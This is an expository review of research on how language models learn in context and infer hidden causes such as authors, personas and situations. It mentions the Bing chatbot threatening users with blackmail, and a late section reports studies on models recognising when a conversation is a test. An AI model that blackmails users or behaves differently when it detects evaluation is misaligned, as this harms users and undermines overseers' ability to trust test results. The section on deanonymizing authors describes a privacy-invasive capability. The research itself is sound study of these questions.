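Xie and colleagues found that small models learned in context only when the training documents had lasting concepts. Other researchers have since varied how items cluster in the data, how many tasks the data contain, whether documents carry labels of their source, and whether people wrote the data. In most of these experiments the researchers generated the data, so they knew exactly what a model had trained on and could test it on data it had not seen.

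### Clustered and rare items

Natural text is bursty, meaning that words appear in clusters. The name "Raskolnikov" is rare in English but appears hundreds of times in *Crime and Punishment*. Learning to use the earlier pages of a book helps a model predict text about any new name, while storing facts about Raskolnikov in its weights helps with very little text. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro et al., 2022) tested whether training on this kind of data leads a transformer to learn from context.

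They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence contained eight drawings, each followed by its label (a number), and then a ninth drawing whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training. In a bursty sequence, the character in the ninth drawing had already appeared three times among the first eight. A second character also appeared three times, so that the model could not rely on picking the most common label. In the remaining sequences, the drawings were chosen at random.

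The model can solve a bursty sequence by recalling the label from its weights, or by finding the matching drawing earlier in the sequence and copying its label. Chan and colleagues measured the two abilities separately. Their in-context test used characters the model had never seen and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 afresh in each sequence, so guessing would score 50%. Their memory test used familiar characters but put no matching drawing in the sequence.

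As the share of bursty training sequences rose, the models got better at labelling new characters and worse at remembering the labels of old ones. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect, as did a further increase to 12,800 by rotating and mirroring the drawings. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many rare characters. It was also stronger when a character could have several labels (but only one within a sequence) and when the drawings of a character varied. All these changes make labels harder to memorise, which probably explains why the models favoured inferring them from context.

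Large language models can both recall facts from training, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and pick up an invented word from one paragraph. Chan and colleagues trained a model to do both by making some characters far more common than others. They used a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the item ranked x is proportional to 1/x<sup>α</sup>. When α was 0, all characters were equally common, and the models learned only from context. When α was large, the models memorised the common characters and lost the ability to learn from context. At α = 1, where the tenth most common item is a tenth as frequent as the first, they did both well. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an α of about 1, although Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on the training set-up.

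The models did almost as well with new characters as with familiar characters given new labels. Chan and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that in-context learning only draws on examples from training. But the result is stronger evidence that the models generalize to new items than that they generalize to new relations, because every bursty training sequence rewarded the rule "same character, same label", and the test applied that rule to new characters.

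Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never beat chance on the new characters, even with as many parameters as the transformer and an extensive search for good settings. But in Xie and colleagues' artificial language, an LSTM beat the transformers. The tasks may explain the difference, since finding one drawing among eight and copying its label suits attention especially well. Neither experiment settles which architectures can learn in context. *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos* (2023) points out that video is also bursty and long-tailed, and that a single object in it can have several valid descriptions.

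### How many tasks a model needs before it can solve new ones

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of tasks instead of the number of items. Like von Oswald and colleagues, they used linear regression. Each task is a list of eight hidden coefficients, w. The model receives up to 16 example pairs, in which y is w·x plus noise, and predicts y for a new x. Earlier experiments had drawn a new w for every training sequence. Raventós and colleagues drew M tasks from a normal distribution and trained the model only on those, with new x values and noise each time. They then tested it on other tasks from the same distribution.

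Two ideal strategies give different answers to such a test. A perfect selector assumes that the true task is on the list. It averages the listed tasks, giving each w<sub>i</sub> a weight proportional to

exp(−(1/2σ²) Σ<sub>j</sub> (y<sub>j</sub> − w<sub>i</sub>·x<sub>j</sub>)²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in most of the experiments. Tasks that fit the examples badly get almost no weight. Ridge regression, the other strategy, ignores the list and treats every task in the bell curve as possible.

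Suppose there is only one coefficient and the list contains only the slopes 1 and 4. The prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit a slope of 2, so the correct answer for x = 3 is 6. The squared errors add up to 5 for slope 1 and 20 for slope 4, so the selector puts almost all its weight on slope 1 and predicts 3. Ridge regression estimates the slope as (1×2 + 2×4)/(1² + 2² + 0.25), or about 1.9, and predicts 5.7. With more examples, ridge regression would get closer to 6, while the selector would stay at 3.

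With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the selector, performing excellently on listed tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression. The effect of further training reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Just below that threshold, training on more sequences per task brought the model closer to the selector, but above it, more sequences brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though the selector would have scored better on the training data. The model had plenty of opportunity to learn the list, since each of 32,768 tasks would have appeared in about 3,900 sequences in the standard run.

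Raventós and colleagues gave the selector a blurred list, with the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still did better. This suggests that the model had not simply memorised the list in a blurred form. They also tested tasks halfway between two listed ones. A model trained on 32 tasks failed on these in the same way as the selector, while one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

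The list also did not have to cover the space of possible tasks densely. That space grows exponentially with the number of coefficients, but the threshold only rose from roughly 2<sup>14</sup> tasks with 8 coefficients to 2<sup>15</sup> with 16 and 2<sup>16</sup> with 32.

Raventós and colleagues' model behaved as if it had a positive prior for infinitely many tasks that it had never seen. This goes against the simplest reading of Xie and colleagues' theory, on which a model can only select concepts from its pretraining. Raventós and colleagues therefore call their model's in-context learning "non-Bayesian", meaning that it departs from the best predictor for the tasks in the training data.

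### Memorising and generalising predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, set out to explain why training can produce a strategy that scores worse on the training data, and why some models learn to generalise and then lose the ability. They trained transformers in three settings. In each, they drew a number of tasks, D (the task diversity), from a broad distribution and built all the training sequences from those tasks.

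In the first setting, each task is an urn with a particular mix of balls. The model sees a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next ball. The second setting is Raventós and colleagues' linear regression. The third is a simplified version of Chan and colleagues' experiment, in which each task is an item paired with a label. A sequence presents several pairs, then a noisy copy of one item, and the model must supply that item's label.

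Wurgaft and colleagues compared the transformers with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor has a prior over only the D training tasks, while the generalising predictor has a prior over the whole distribution those tasks came from. In regression, the memorising predictor is the selector and the generalising one is ridge regression. In classification, the memorising predictor uses labels from training, and the generalising one copies the label from the matching item in the sequence.

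Suppose the training data contained two urns, one with 20% red balls and one with 90%, and the test uses a new urn with 60%. After 6 red balls in 10 draws, the memorising predictor gives the 90% urn about twice the weight of the 20% urn and puts the chance of red at 67%. The generalising predictor adds one imaginary ball of each colour to the counts, which gives 7/12, or 58%. After 60 red balls in 100 draws, the generalising predictor's estimate is about 60%, while the memorising predictor's is about 90% because it now gives almost all the weight to the 90% urn.

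For each amount of training and level of task diversity, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how close the transformer's predictions were to those of each ideal predictor. The same pattern appeared in all three settings. The transformer resembled the memorising predictor when there were few tasks and the generalising one when there were many. At intermediate diversity, it came close to the generalising predictor early in training, then moved to the memorising one. Researchers call this transient generalisation, and Chan and colleagues had already noticed a similar decline in some of their runs.

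Their explanation is a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The memorising predictor nearly always fits the training data better, but it has to store every task, so it becomes more complex as the list grows. The generalising predictor stays the same size. If neural networks favour simple solutions at first and give them up only as evidence accumulates, the generalising predictor should have an early lead. In symbols, the log-odds in favour of the memorising predictor are

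η = γ·N<sup>1−α</sup>·ΔL − log 2·(K<sub>M</sub><sup>β</sup> − K<sub>G</sub><sup>β</sup>)

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss (prediction error) on the training data is than the generalising predictor's. K<sub>M</sub> and K<sub>G</sub> are the complexities of the two predictors. In theory, a predictor's complexity is the length of the shortest program that implements it. That length can't be computed in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data for each predictor and used the size of the smallest file. The constants α, β and γ describe how quickly the network learns and how strongly it favours simplicity, and the researchers fitted them to the transformers' behaviour. When η is negative, the generalising predictor has more weight. The equation describes the competition between the predictors as a second round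 of Bayesian inference, in which training updates the odds of each predictor just as a prompt updates the odds of each concept.

Adding training tasks helps generalisation by making the memorising predictor more complex and by reducing its advantage, ΔL. The advantage shrinks because a long enough list of tasks gives nearly the same predictions as the full distribution. The switch to memorising comes at the amount of training N where η is zero, which is proportional to (complexity term/ΔL)<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>. If α is 0.5 and the extra tasks double the complexity term and halve ΔL, the switch takes 16 times as much training. If ΔL becomes small enough, the switch may not happen within any realistic amount of training.

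The equation has only three fitted constants, but it predicted the transformers' outputs well, including under conditions the researchers had not used for fitting. The average R² was 0.97 for regression (1 would be a perfect fit), the rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and agreement on the classification task was 0.92. The fit was worse late in training, when some models moved towards memorising more slowly than predicted.

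Widening the network's layers led to more memorising at the same task diversity. Raventós and colleagues had also found that a small transformer needed more tasks to generalise when it was made deeper or wider. In these experiments, adding more sequences from the same short list of tasks made generalisation worse.

The two groups disagree about what happens at high diversity. Raventós and colleagues report that, above the threshold, a model only gets closer to ridge regression as training continues. In their small transformers, this held even when they trained four times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even their high-diversity urn models drifted slowly towards memorising. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, the threshold partly depends on when the researchers stopped training.

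They also object to the label "non-Bayesian", because the generalising predictor is the best one for the full distribution and learning it is reasonable for a learner that favours simple strategies. This dispute is mostly about words, since both groups describe similar behaviour, but the objection keeps part of Xie and colleagues' theory viable. The calculation can still be Bayesian if training produces a prior broader than the training data.

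These experiments come closest to directly testing whether a model selects a known task or generalises to a new one. A correct answer from a finished language model fits both explanations, because nobody has a list of the tasks in its training data. In these experiments, the researchers know which tasks are in the training data, and each strategy has an exact formula. The two formulas give different answers to the same prompt, so the researchers can measure which strategy the network follows instead of inferring it from a score. They find both strategies, sometimes in the same network at different times.

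However, the generalisation is narrow. In each experiment, the network learned a family of tasks from some of its members. A new urn differs only in its proportions, and a new regression task is still a straight-line relationship. The equivalent in the letter-string puzzles is continuing a familiar rule from an unfamiliar starting letter. Neither experiment requires the network to invent the slippage from "letter" to "group of letters", which would be a different kind of achievement.

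### Labelling the source

A model that must infer each document's source might learn faster if told the source. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with invented biographies, such as a paragraph giving Anya Briar Forger's birthday, university and employer. Because they had generated all the facts, they could estimate how many bits of information a model had stored. A GPT-2-style model stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times.

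Allen-Zhu and Li then added seven tokens of junk text to the training data for each useful token. With 100 exposures to each fact, the model stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. When every useful document began with a special token, the model stored half as much as it did without the junk. It had to learn during training, without explicit instruction, that documents with this token were the ones worth remembering. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a domain name such as wikipedia.org could have the same effect in real data.

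Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained models on web text labelled with its source. They give the example of Tim Cook, who appears both in biographies as Apple's chief executive and in memes about not cooking any more. Their method, MeCo, puts the domain name before each document for the first 90% of training, but the model is not trained to predict the domain name. The last 10% uses documents without domain names, so that the model learns to work without them.

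A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and common sense. Standard training gave 55.7% on the same amount of text and took 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo got the same score with a third less data. MeCo also helped at other sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. The final stage without names was essential, because a model trained with names throughout averaged only 50.3% when tested without them. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, though they argue that chance variation should be small.

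Replacing each domain name with a random string worked as well as using the real name, at 56.7%. The training benefit therefore comes from marking which documents belong together, not from the meaning of a name such as "wikipedia". Short topic descriptions written by another language model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6%. Keeping only the ending of the domain name, such as "org", gave 56.2%, presumably because the groups were too broad.

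Putting a real site name at the start of the prompt also changed the model's accuracy on a common-sense test given without examples. Accuracy rose from 54.7% to 60.9% with www.factmonster.com, a trivia site, and fell to 53.6% with boards.4chan.org, a message board known for offensive posts. The model had learned to associate different behaviour with different sources.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web text to compare three kinds of label: full web addresses, quality scores from 0 to 5, and topic and format labels with 576 possible combinations. Labelled and unlabelled documents were mixed nine to one throughout training. Only the addresses sped up learning. On an average of nine tests with five examples in each prompt, the model with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match standard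 training on 100 billion. By the end of training, it scored 47.8%, compared with 46.7% for standard training, 46.6% for quality scores and 46.7% for topic and format labels. Adding quality scores to the addresses eliminated the gain.

The topic result may differ from that of Gao and colleagues because their topic descriptions were much more specific than 576 fixed categories. Unlike a topic label, a full web address also identifies a site, and with it an author or an editorial style. Topic labels were still useful for steering. When Fan and colleagues supplied a suitable label at test time, the average score of the model trained with topic labels rose from 46.7% to 47.5%.

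Fan and colleagues could not reproduce MeCo's benefit. Their version scored 46.7%, the same as standard training, possibly because they used different data and test software. Both groups found that addresses help, so the evidence for using addresses is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of removing them.

Addresses also gave almost no gain when the prompt contained no examples (46.9% against 46.7% for standard training). Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, had already found a possible reason using an artificial language. They built 32 related grammars by making five choices, each between two sets of rules. They trained some models with labels showing one, three or all five of those choices at the start of half the sequences, and others with no labels. At test time, all the models were given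 the beginning of a string without labels and had to complete it grammatically.

| Labels in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One of five | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three of five | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Given only five tokens, the models trained with three or five labels failed almost completely. Higuchi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify the grammar from each model's internal activity. After five tokens, the classifiers performed at about chance level for those models but succeeded for the model trained without labels. The gap had mostly closed after 50 to 100 tokens.

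In their explanation, the model has to infer the label from the text and predict the text given the label. Labels make the prediction easier to learn, but they take away practice at the inference. A long prompt makes the source obvious, so the lack of practice does little harm, and the model benefits from knowing each source better. This fits what Fan and colleagues found, since five worked examples make a long prompt.

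The collapse on short prompts is real, but its cause is less certain than this explanation suggests. The models with and without labels had almost the same average error in predicting the next token, even at the fifth position, where poor inference should have increased the error. The scoring is also lenient, since a string counts as grammatical if the combined rules of all 32 grammars allow it, so the table does not directly measure whether a model identified the right grammar. The benefit on longer prompts was modest, and almost absent in the models with all five labels.

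### Genomes in place of human text

Language might have some special structure that makes in-context learning possible. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested this with Evo2, a family of models trained mainly to predict the next nucleotide (A, C, G or T) in DNA. They compared it with versions of the Qwen3 language models that had no instruction tuning. The largest models in the two families took similar amounts of computation to train.

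The Evo2 and Qwen3 models had to work out the same 100 rules for changing one string of eight bits into another. A rule might reverse the string, flip every bit, or output all 1s if most of the bits are 1s. Each rule was either one of 30 basic operations or a combination of two. Evo2 received the strings as nucleotides and Qwen3 as digits, so 1010 might become TATA for Evo2 and 3131 for Qwen3. The assignment of symbols to bits changed at random from trial to trial, and there was no separator between an input and its output. Prompts contained between 1 and 128 examples, and only a completely correct output string counted.

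In both the Evo2 and Qwen3 families, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples doubled. With 128 examples, the 7- and 40-billion-parameter Evo2 models got more than 40% right, and the largest Qwen3 model, with 14 billion parameters, got nearly 35%. A baseline that always gave the most common output in the prompt did worse and did not improve with more examples, so the models must have used the relation between input and output.

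The largest Evo2 model was better than Qwen3 at rules that involve the whole string. In only eight trials per rule, it copied the input correctly five times and flipped every bit correctly five times, while Qwen3 did so once and never, respectively. Qwen3 was better at some rules that depend on counting, such as whether there are more 0s than 1s.

Evo2's lead does not show that it is the better learner. Evo2 was trained only on long sequences of four symbols, while strings of digits without separators are unusual for Qwen3. Qwen3 copies strings easily when the examples have arrows and line breaks. Breslow and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that a genome model can learn in context, and leave a fuller comparison to later work.

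The Evo2 result is strong evidence that a model can learn context inference without exam papers, dictionaries or lists of solved problems, because Evo2 was trained on genomes. Most of the rules also have no obvious biological meaning, so approximate retrieval is a less plausible explanation here than for a published letter-string puzzle. Copying may be an exception, because genomes contain many repeated sequences.

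The result does not show that training on any large dataset would produce in-context learning. Breslow and colleagues favour the view that it comes from compressing pattern-rich data at a large scale, but they accept that language and DNA may share the statistical properties that matter. Chan and colleagues found two such properties, repeats and clusters, to be important. Separating the two explanations would require training an equally large model on data without those properties.

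### From small models to large ones

Small synthetic experiments are useful because they can establish causes. Chan and colleagues changed only the proportion of bursty sequences, so the resulting change in in-context learning must have come from that. Causes are harder to isolate in web text, which differs from other data in many ways at once, and few groups can afford to retrain a large model to test each difference.

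Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a collection of text into tasks, let alone count them. Translating into French could be one task, or a separate one for each subject and style. Nobody can therefore say whether a language model is above or below a threshold like theirs. Wurgaft and colleagues' results suggest opposing effects in language models. Web text is far more varied than a list of urns, which should favour generalising, but large models have more room to memorise.

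Breslow and colleagues object more fundamentally that the regression models are explicitly trained to learn in context, because their training data are lists of examples, whereas language models and Evo2 acquire the ability without such training. They regard the two as different phenomena. They cite work in which a model trained on straight lines and cosine curves failed on functions that combined the two, although language models can handle a wide range of problems. If they are right, a small model's failure to combine rules and its success at generalising are both weak evidence about large models.

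Source labels are a rare case in which researchers have tested the same idea at both small and large scale. Allen-Zhu and Li's suggestion about domain names held up in models with billions of parameters. Higuchi and colleagues' warning about short prompts held up only in part. In their artificial language, full labels cut accuracy on the shortest usable prompts from 81% to zero. In Fan and colleagues' web-trained model, addresses brought no clear benefit when the prompt had no examples, but they did no harm.

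## What trained language models infer about authors, readers and situations

Researchers can check what a trained model infers from a text by comparing its guesses with facts such as a Reddit user's age, a chess player's rating, or whether a conversation was a test. They can do this for individual cases even though nobody can list the hidden tasks behind web text.

### Authors as hidden causes

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that predicting human text requires some model of the person who wrote it. People's beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be lead them to form an intention to communicate, which produces the words. A language model is trained only on the words, but to continue a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", it has to predict what else a believer in sentient rutabagas would say, even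 though few such people have written anything.

Andreas claims that language models, while predicting text, sometimes form rough, partial representations of the author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then influence what the models write. The second claim needs its own evidence, because a network can contain information that it never uses.

A toy experiment illustrates both claims. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes another, and type O believes all of them, even those that contradict each other. Each of the 10,000 articles consisted of ten statements by a single unnamed author. Andreas trained an LSTM on the articles, then trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity. The classifier identified the author type of new articles 98% of the time using only the activity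 at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to its average state for type A articles, 89% of its output was what a type A author would write. The network has no consistent beliefs of its own because its training articles contradict one another, but it can write as one type of author at a time.

Real authors don't write lists of propositions, so Andreas also reviews evidence from ordinary text. In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. The activity of a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review's rating was good or bad, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints. This supports both claims, although liking a product is a fairly simple state of mind.

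Another case comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers online are wrong. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. But the Professor Smith prompt stated the author's goal, which left the model little to infer. Andreas concludes only that models represent limited parts of an author's beliefs and goals.

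### Role play

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe similar behaviour in terms of characters. To turn a pretrained model into a chatbot, developers put a hidden script before the user's first message. The script describes a helpful assistant and includes sample dialogue, and the model continues it with what such a character would probably say. The user's messages then extend the script and can change the character. In February 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine threatened users with blackmail and declared its love for them. On the role-play reading, those conversations had come to resemble the many stories in the training data about rejected lovers and rogue machines.

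Shanahan and colleagues add that the model doesn't settle on one character. Suppose a chatbot has to think of an object in a game of twenty questions. It doesn't choose one at the start, but gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits those answers, and if the user regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Characters work in the same way, with each turn of the conversation ruling some out. This is close to the Bayesian account, with characters as the latent concepts. Shanahan and colleagues concede that a chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in hidden notes. Many current models do write hidden reasoning before they answer.

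Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network represents characters internally, so behavioural evidence is enough to support their account. Andreas makes claims about internal representations, and testing those claims properly requires measuring or changing a network's internal activity.

Neither account fully describes a finished chatbot, because developers train it further after pretraining. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, compared seven pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on conversations from five collections. If a model has captured how people write, human text should be about as predictable to it as its own output. This was roughly true of the pretrained models. The instruction-tuned versions assigned very high probabilities to their own output and much lower ones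 to human text. Kang and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model is a mixture of speakers that context narrows down, and that instruction tuning replaces most of the mixture with one assistant's voice. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, since only the tuned models received an instruction to play the user.

### Estimating a chess player's strength

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small transformers to predict the next character in 16 million online chess games, written as strings like "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models received neither the rules nor the players' ratings, which come with online games. Knowing a player's strength helps with this task because a strong player will usually take an undefended bishop, while a weak one may not notice it.

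Karvonen then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model and 69.3% of the time on a network of the same size with random weights, so only about 21 percentage points of its accuracy came from what the model had learned. Leaving out players rated between 1550 and 2050 also made the task easier. When a probe had to estimate the exact rating, its average error was 150 rating points, compared with 215 for an untrained network.

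To test whether the model used this information, Karvonen subtracted its average activity in 2,000 games by weak players from its average in 2,000 games by strong ones. In ordinary games against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, adding the resulting "skill vector" to the model's activity raised its win rate only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting the vector cut the win rate to 11.9%.

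The effect was much larger in games that opened with 20 random moves. The model won 16.7% of these games without the skill vector and 43.2% with it. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like the work of bad players, so the model predicts more bad moves even though it can play better. If so, the model is inferring the players' skill from context and winning less often as a result. But random openings also produce unfamiliar positions, and the vector might help with those for some other reason.

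This model was trained only to predict the next character, so its estimate of players' skill must be a by-product of prediction. But its training data consisted entirely of chess games, which are far more uniform than internet text.

### Personal details and names

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, location and income. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct for 85.5% of attributes, and one of its top three guesses was correct for 95.2%. Its accuracy was 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location and 62.5% for income. In one example, a commenter complains about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 answers Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

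GPT-4's answer counted as correct when it matched the label the researchers had chosen by reading the profile, sometimes with the help of a search engine. If a user lied about their age and fooled both the researchers and GPT-4, the answer would still count as correct. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 reads a profile about as well as a careful person, but not how often its inferences about the author are true.

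Staab and colleagues also used commercial software to remove names, places, ages and dates from the comments. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. For the attributes the researchers had found easiest to label, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9%, presumably because many users had stated them outright. Accuracy fell less for harder attributes, where GPT-4 had relied on indirect clues such as regional slang.

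Newer systems can often name the author. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a language model web search and summaries of what 338 Hacker News users had posted. The summaries left out names and other direct identifiers. The model correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. All of these users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they may have been easier to find than people who hide their identity.

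Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave each model a single text, without a search engine, a list of candidates or other samples of the author's writing. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviews had 3,342 authors, and neither the texts nor the names had ever been public, so the model can't have memorised the answers. It also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments.

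How often the model identified an author depended on how much of that person's other writing it had probably been trained on. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by users with none. Desai and colleagues also asked the model to rate its familiarity with each ICML reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It identified who wrote 76% of reviews by people it rated 3 and none of the reviews by people it rated 0.

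Some of this pattern is unavoidable, since a model can't name someone it has never encountered. Naming an author means selecting from a known list, like the task selection in the Bayesian account, although the model still has to match a new text to the right person. A model can infer attributes such as age and location even for a stranger, using general patterns in how people write.

Desai and colleagues also tested whether models are better at imitating authors they can recognise. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum, had it write two comments in that user's style, and then asked it who had written each one. Among accounts it rated as familiar, it named the intended user for 45% of those it had also identified from real comments and 4% of those it had not. This fits Andreas's claim that what a model infers about an author also shapes what it writes. But the same model wrote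 and judged the imitations, and no person checked their quality.

### What a correct guess rests on

A model may name an author because of an ordinary clue in the text, such as a reviewer citing their own papers. In a set of 1,559 public reviews, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of the reviews that contained such a citation and 17% of those that did not.

The topic can also reveal who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords from each of 34 recent papers and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers, and for 53% when it had the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, the model was right for 76%. Much of the success in identifying who wrote a paper could therefore come from knowing which researchers work on which topics.

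Style mattered more in peer reviews than in papers. When another model rewrote a set of private reviews to disguise their style but keep their content, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. The same rewriting lowered Opus 5.5's accuracy on papers only from 35% to 31%.

Using such cues is legitimate because a reader has nothing else to go on, but they can mislead. Lee (2026) tested this in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* with three students' exam answers about happiness. The 17-year-old had written formally and with many caveats, while the 45-year-old had written about season tickets for ice hockey. Six models had to match the answers to three descriptions giving age and sex. In a separate condition, they had to estimate the ages without any options.

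| Model | All answers matched correctly | 17-year-old's answer given to an adult | 17-year-old's age estimated within three years, no options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 81% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 90% | 0% |

The first column gives the percentage of individual matches that were correct, where chance is 33%. Fable 5 seems to have relied on comparing the three options to get its high score, since it rarely came close to the teenager's age without them.

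Lee used only three texts, deliberately choosing ones that reverse the usual pattern, so the experiment doesn't show how often models misjudge age. If formal writing usually comes from adults, guessing an adult is reasonable, and even an ideal Bayesian reader would sometimes be wrong. The models' confidence is harder to defend, as the three weakest reported an average of 73–88%. Adding one sentence saying that writers may adapt to their audience raised one model's accuracy by 21 percentage points but had no detectable effect on the three weakest. Students write differently for a teacher than for their friends, so inferring who wrote a text also requires inferring its intended reader.

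Post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, also makes it harder to tell how models learned to make these inferences. Developers use it to teach models to follow instructions, reason and avoid harmful answers, and they rarely publish the data. If the data included exercises in guessing people's ages or spotting AI-written text, a model's success at those tasks would not show that it had learned them by predicting text. This problem affects the chatbots in the studies by Staab, Desai and Lee, but not the chess model or the review network, which had no post-training. Testing matched models before and after post-training, as Kang and colleagues did for conversation, would help separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

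### Telling a test from ordinary use

A situation can also be the hidden cause of a text. Researchers have used three methods to measure whether models can detect that a conversation is a test.

One way to measure how often a model recognises tests is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers and count how often it mentions being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the technical report published with the model, in which such mentions rose from 20% to 80% during training. This method gives a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

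Another method is to show a model a finished conversation and ask whether it was a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 conversations from 61 sources. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions with tools.

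Li and colleagues updated this method with 413 conversations from tests, including some from recent system cards, and 333 from ordinary use. For each model, they chose up to five yes-or-no questions that worked well on a fifth of the data. They scored each conversation by the share of answers that indicated a test. Twelve models reached AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. In each closed-model family, the newest model did best.

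Some of this accuracy could come from differences that have little to do with testing. About 76% of the test conversations were chats, compared with 56% of the ordinary ones. A model that labeled every chat a test and every agentic task ordinary use would score about 0.60. Li and colleagues also found that which model wrote an ordinary conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would explain none. All the models rated conversations written by Claude as more like ordinary use. Regenerating the last few messages with a different model did not remove the effect, so Li and colleagues adjusted the scores statistically.

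The third method is to train a probe on a model's internal activity, as Karvonen did for chess. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated test prompts from ordinary prompts in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Probing avoids putting the idea of a test into the model's input, but a probe can also pick up any other difference between the two sets of prompts.

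### Assigned personas and the model's defaults

In the cases so far, a model had to infer who or what was behind a text. When the prompt assigns a persona, the model only has to act accordingly. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) studied both situations in one experiment. One language model shopped for headphones on behalf of a consumer described in its prompt, such as a consultant who travels often. The prompt gave no budget, but the researchers had written the six consumer descriptions to suggest budgets from $50 to $500. Another model read the conversation with the seller and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

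The other model's estimates of the buyer's budget rose by an average of $1.00 for each extra dollar in the intended budget, with an average error of $48. When the prompt instead stated a budget and told the buyer model to keep it secret, the estimates rose by only $0.21 per dollar. In the conversations where the prompt described a consumer, the estimates still rose by $0.93 per dollar after all mentions of the buyer's job, lifestyle and possessions were removed. The other model could therefore infer the assigned persona from how the buyer model shopped. However, no real consumers took part, and the two language models may share stereotypes about how consultants buy headphones.

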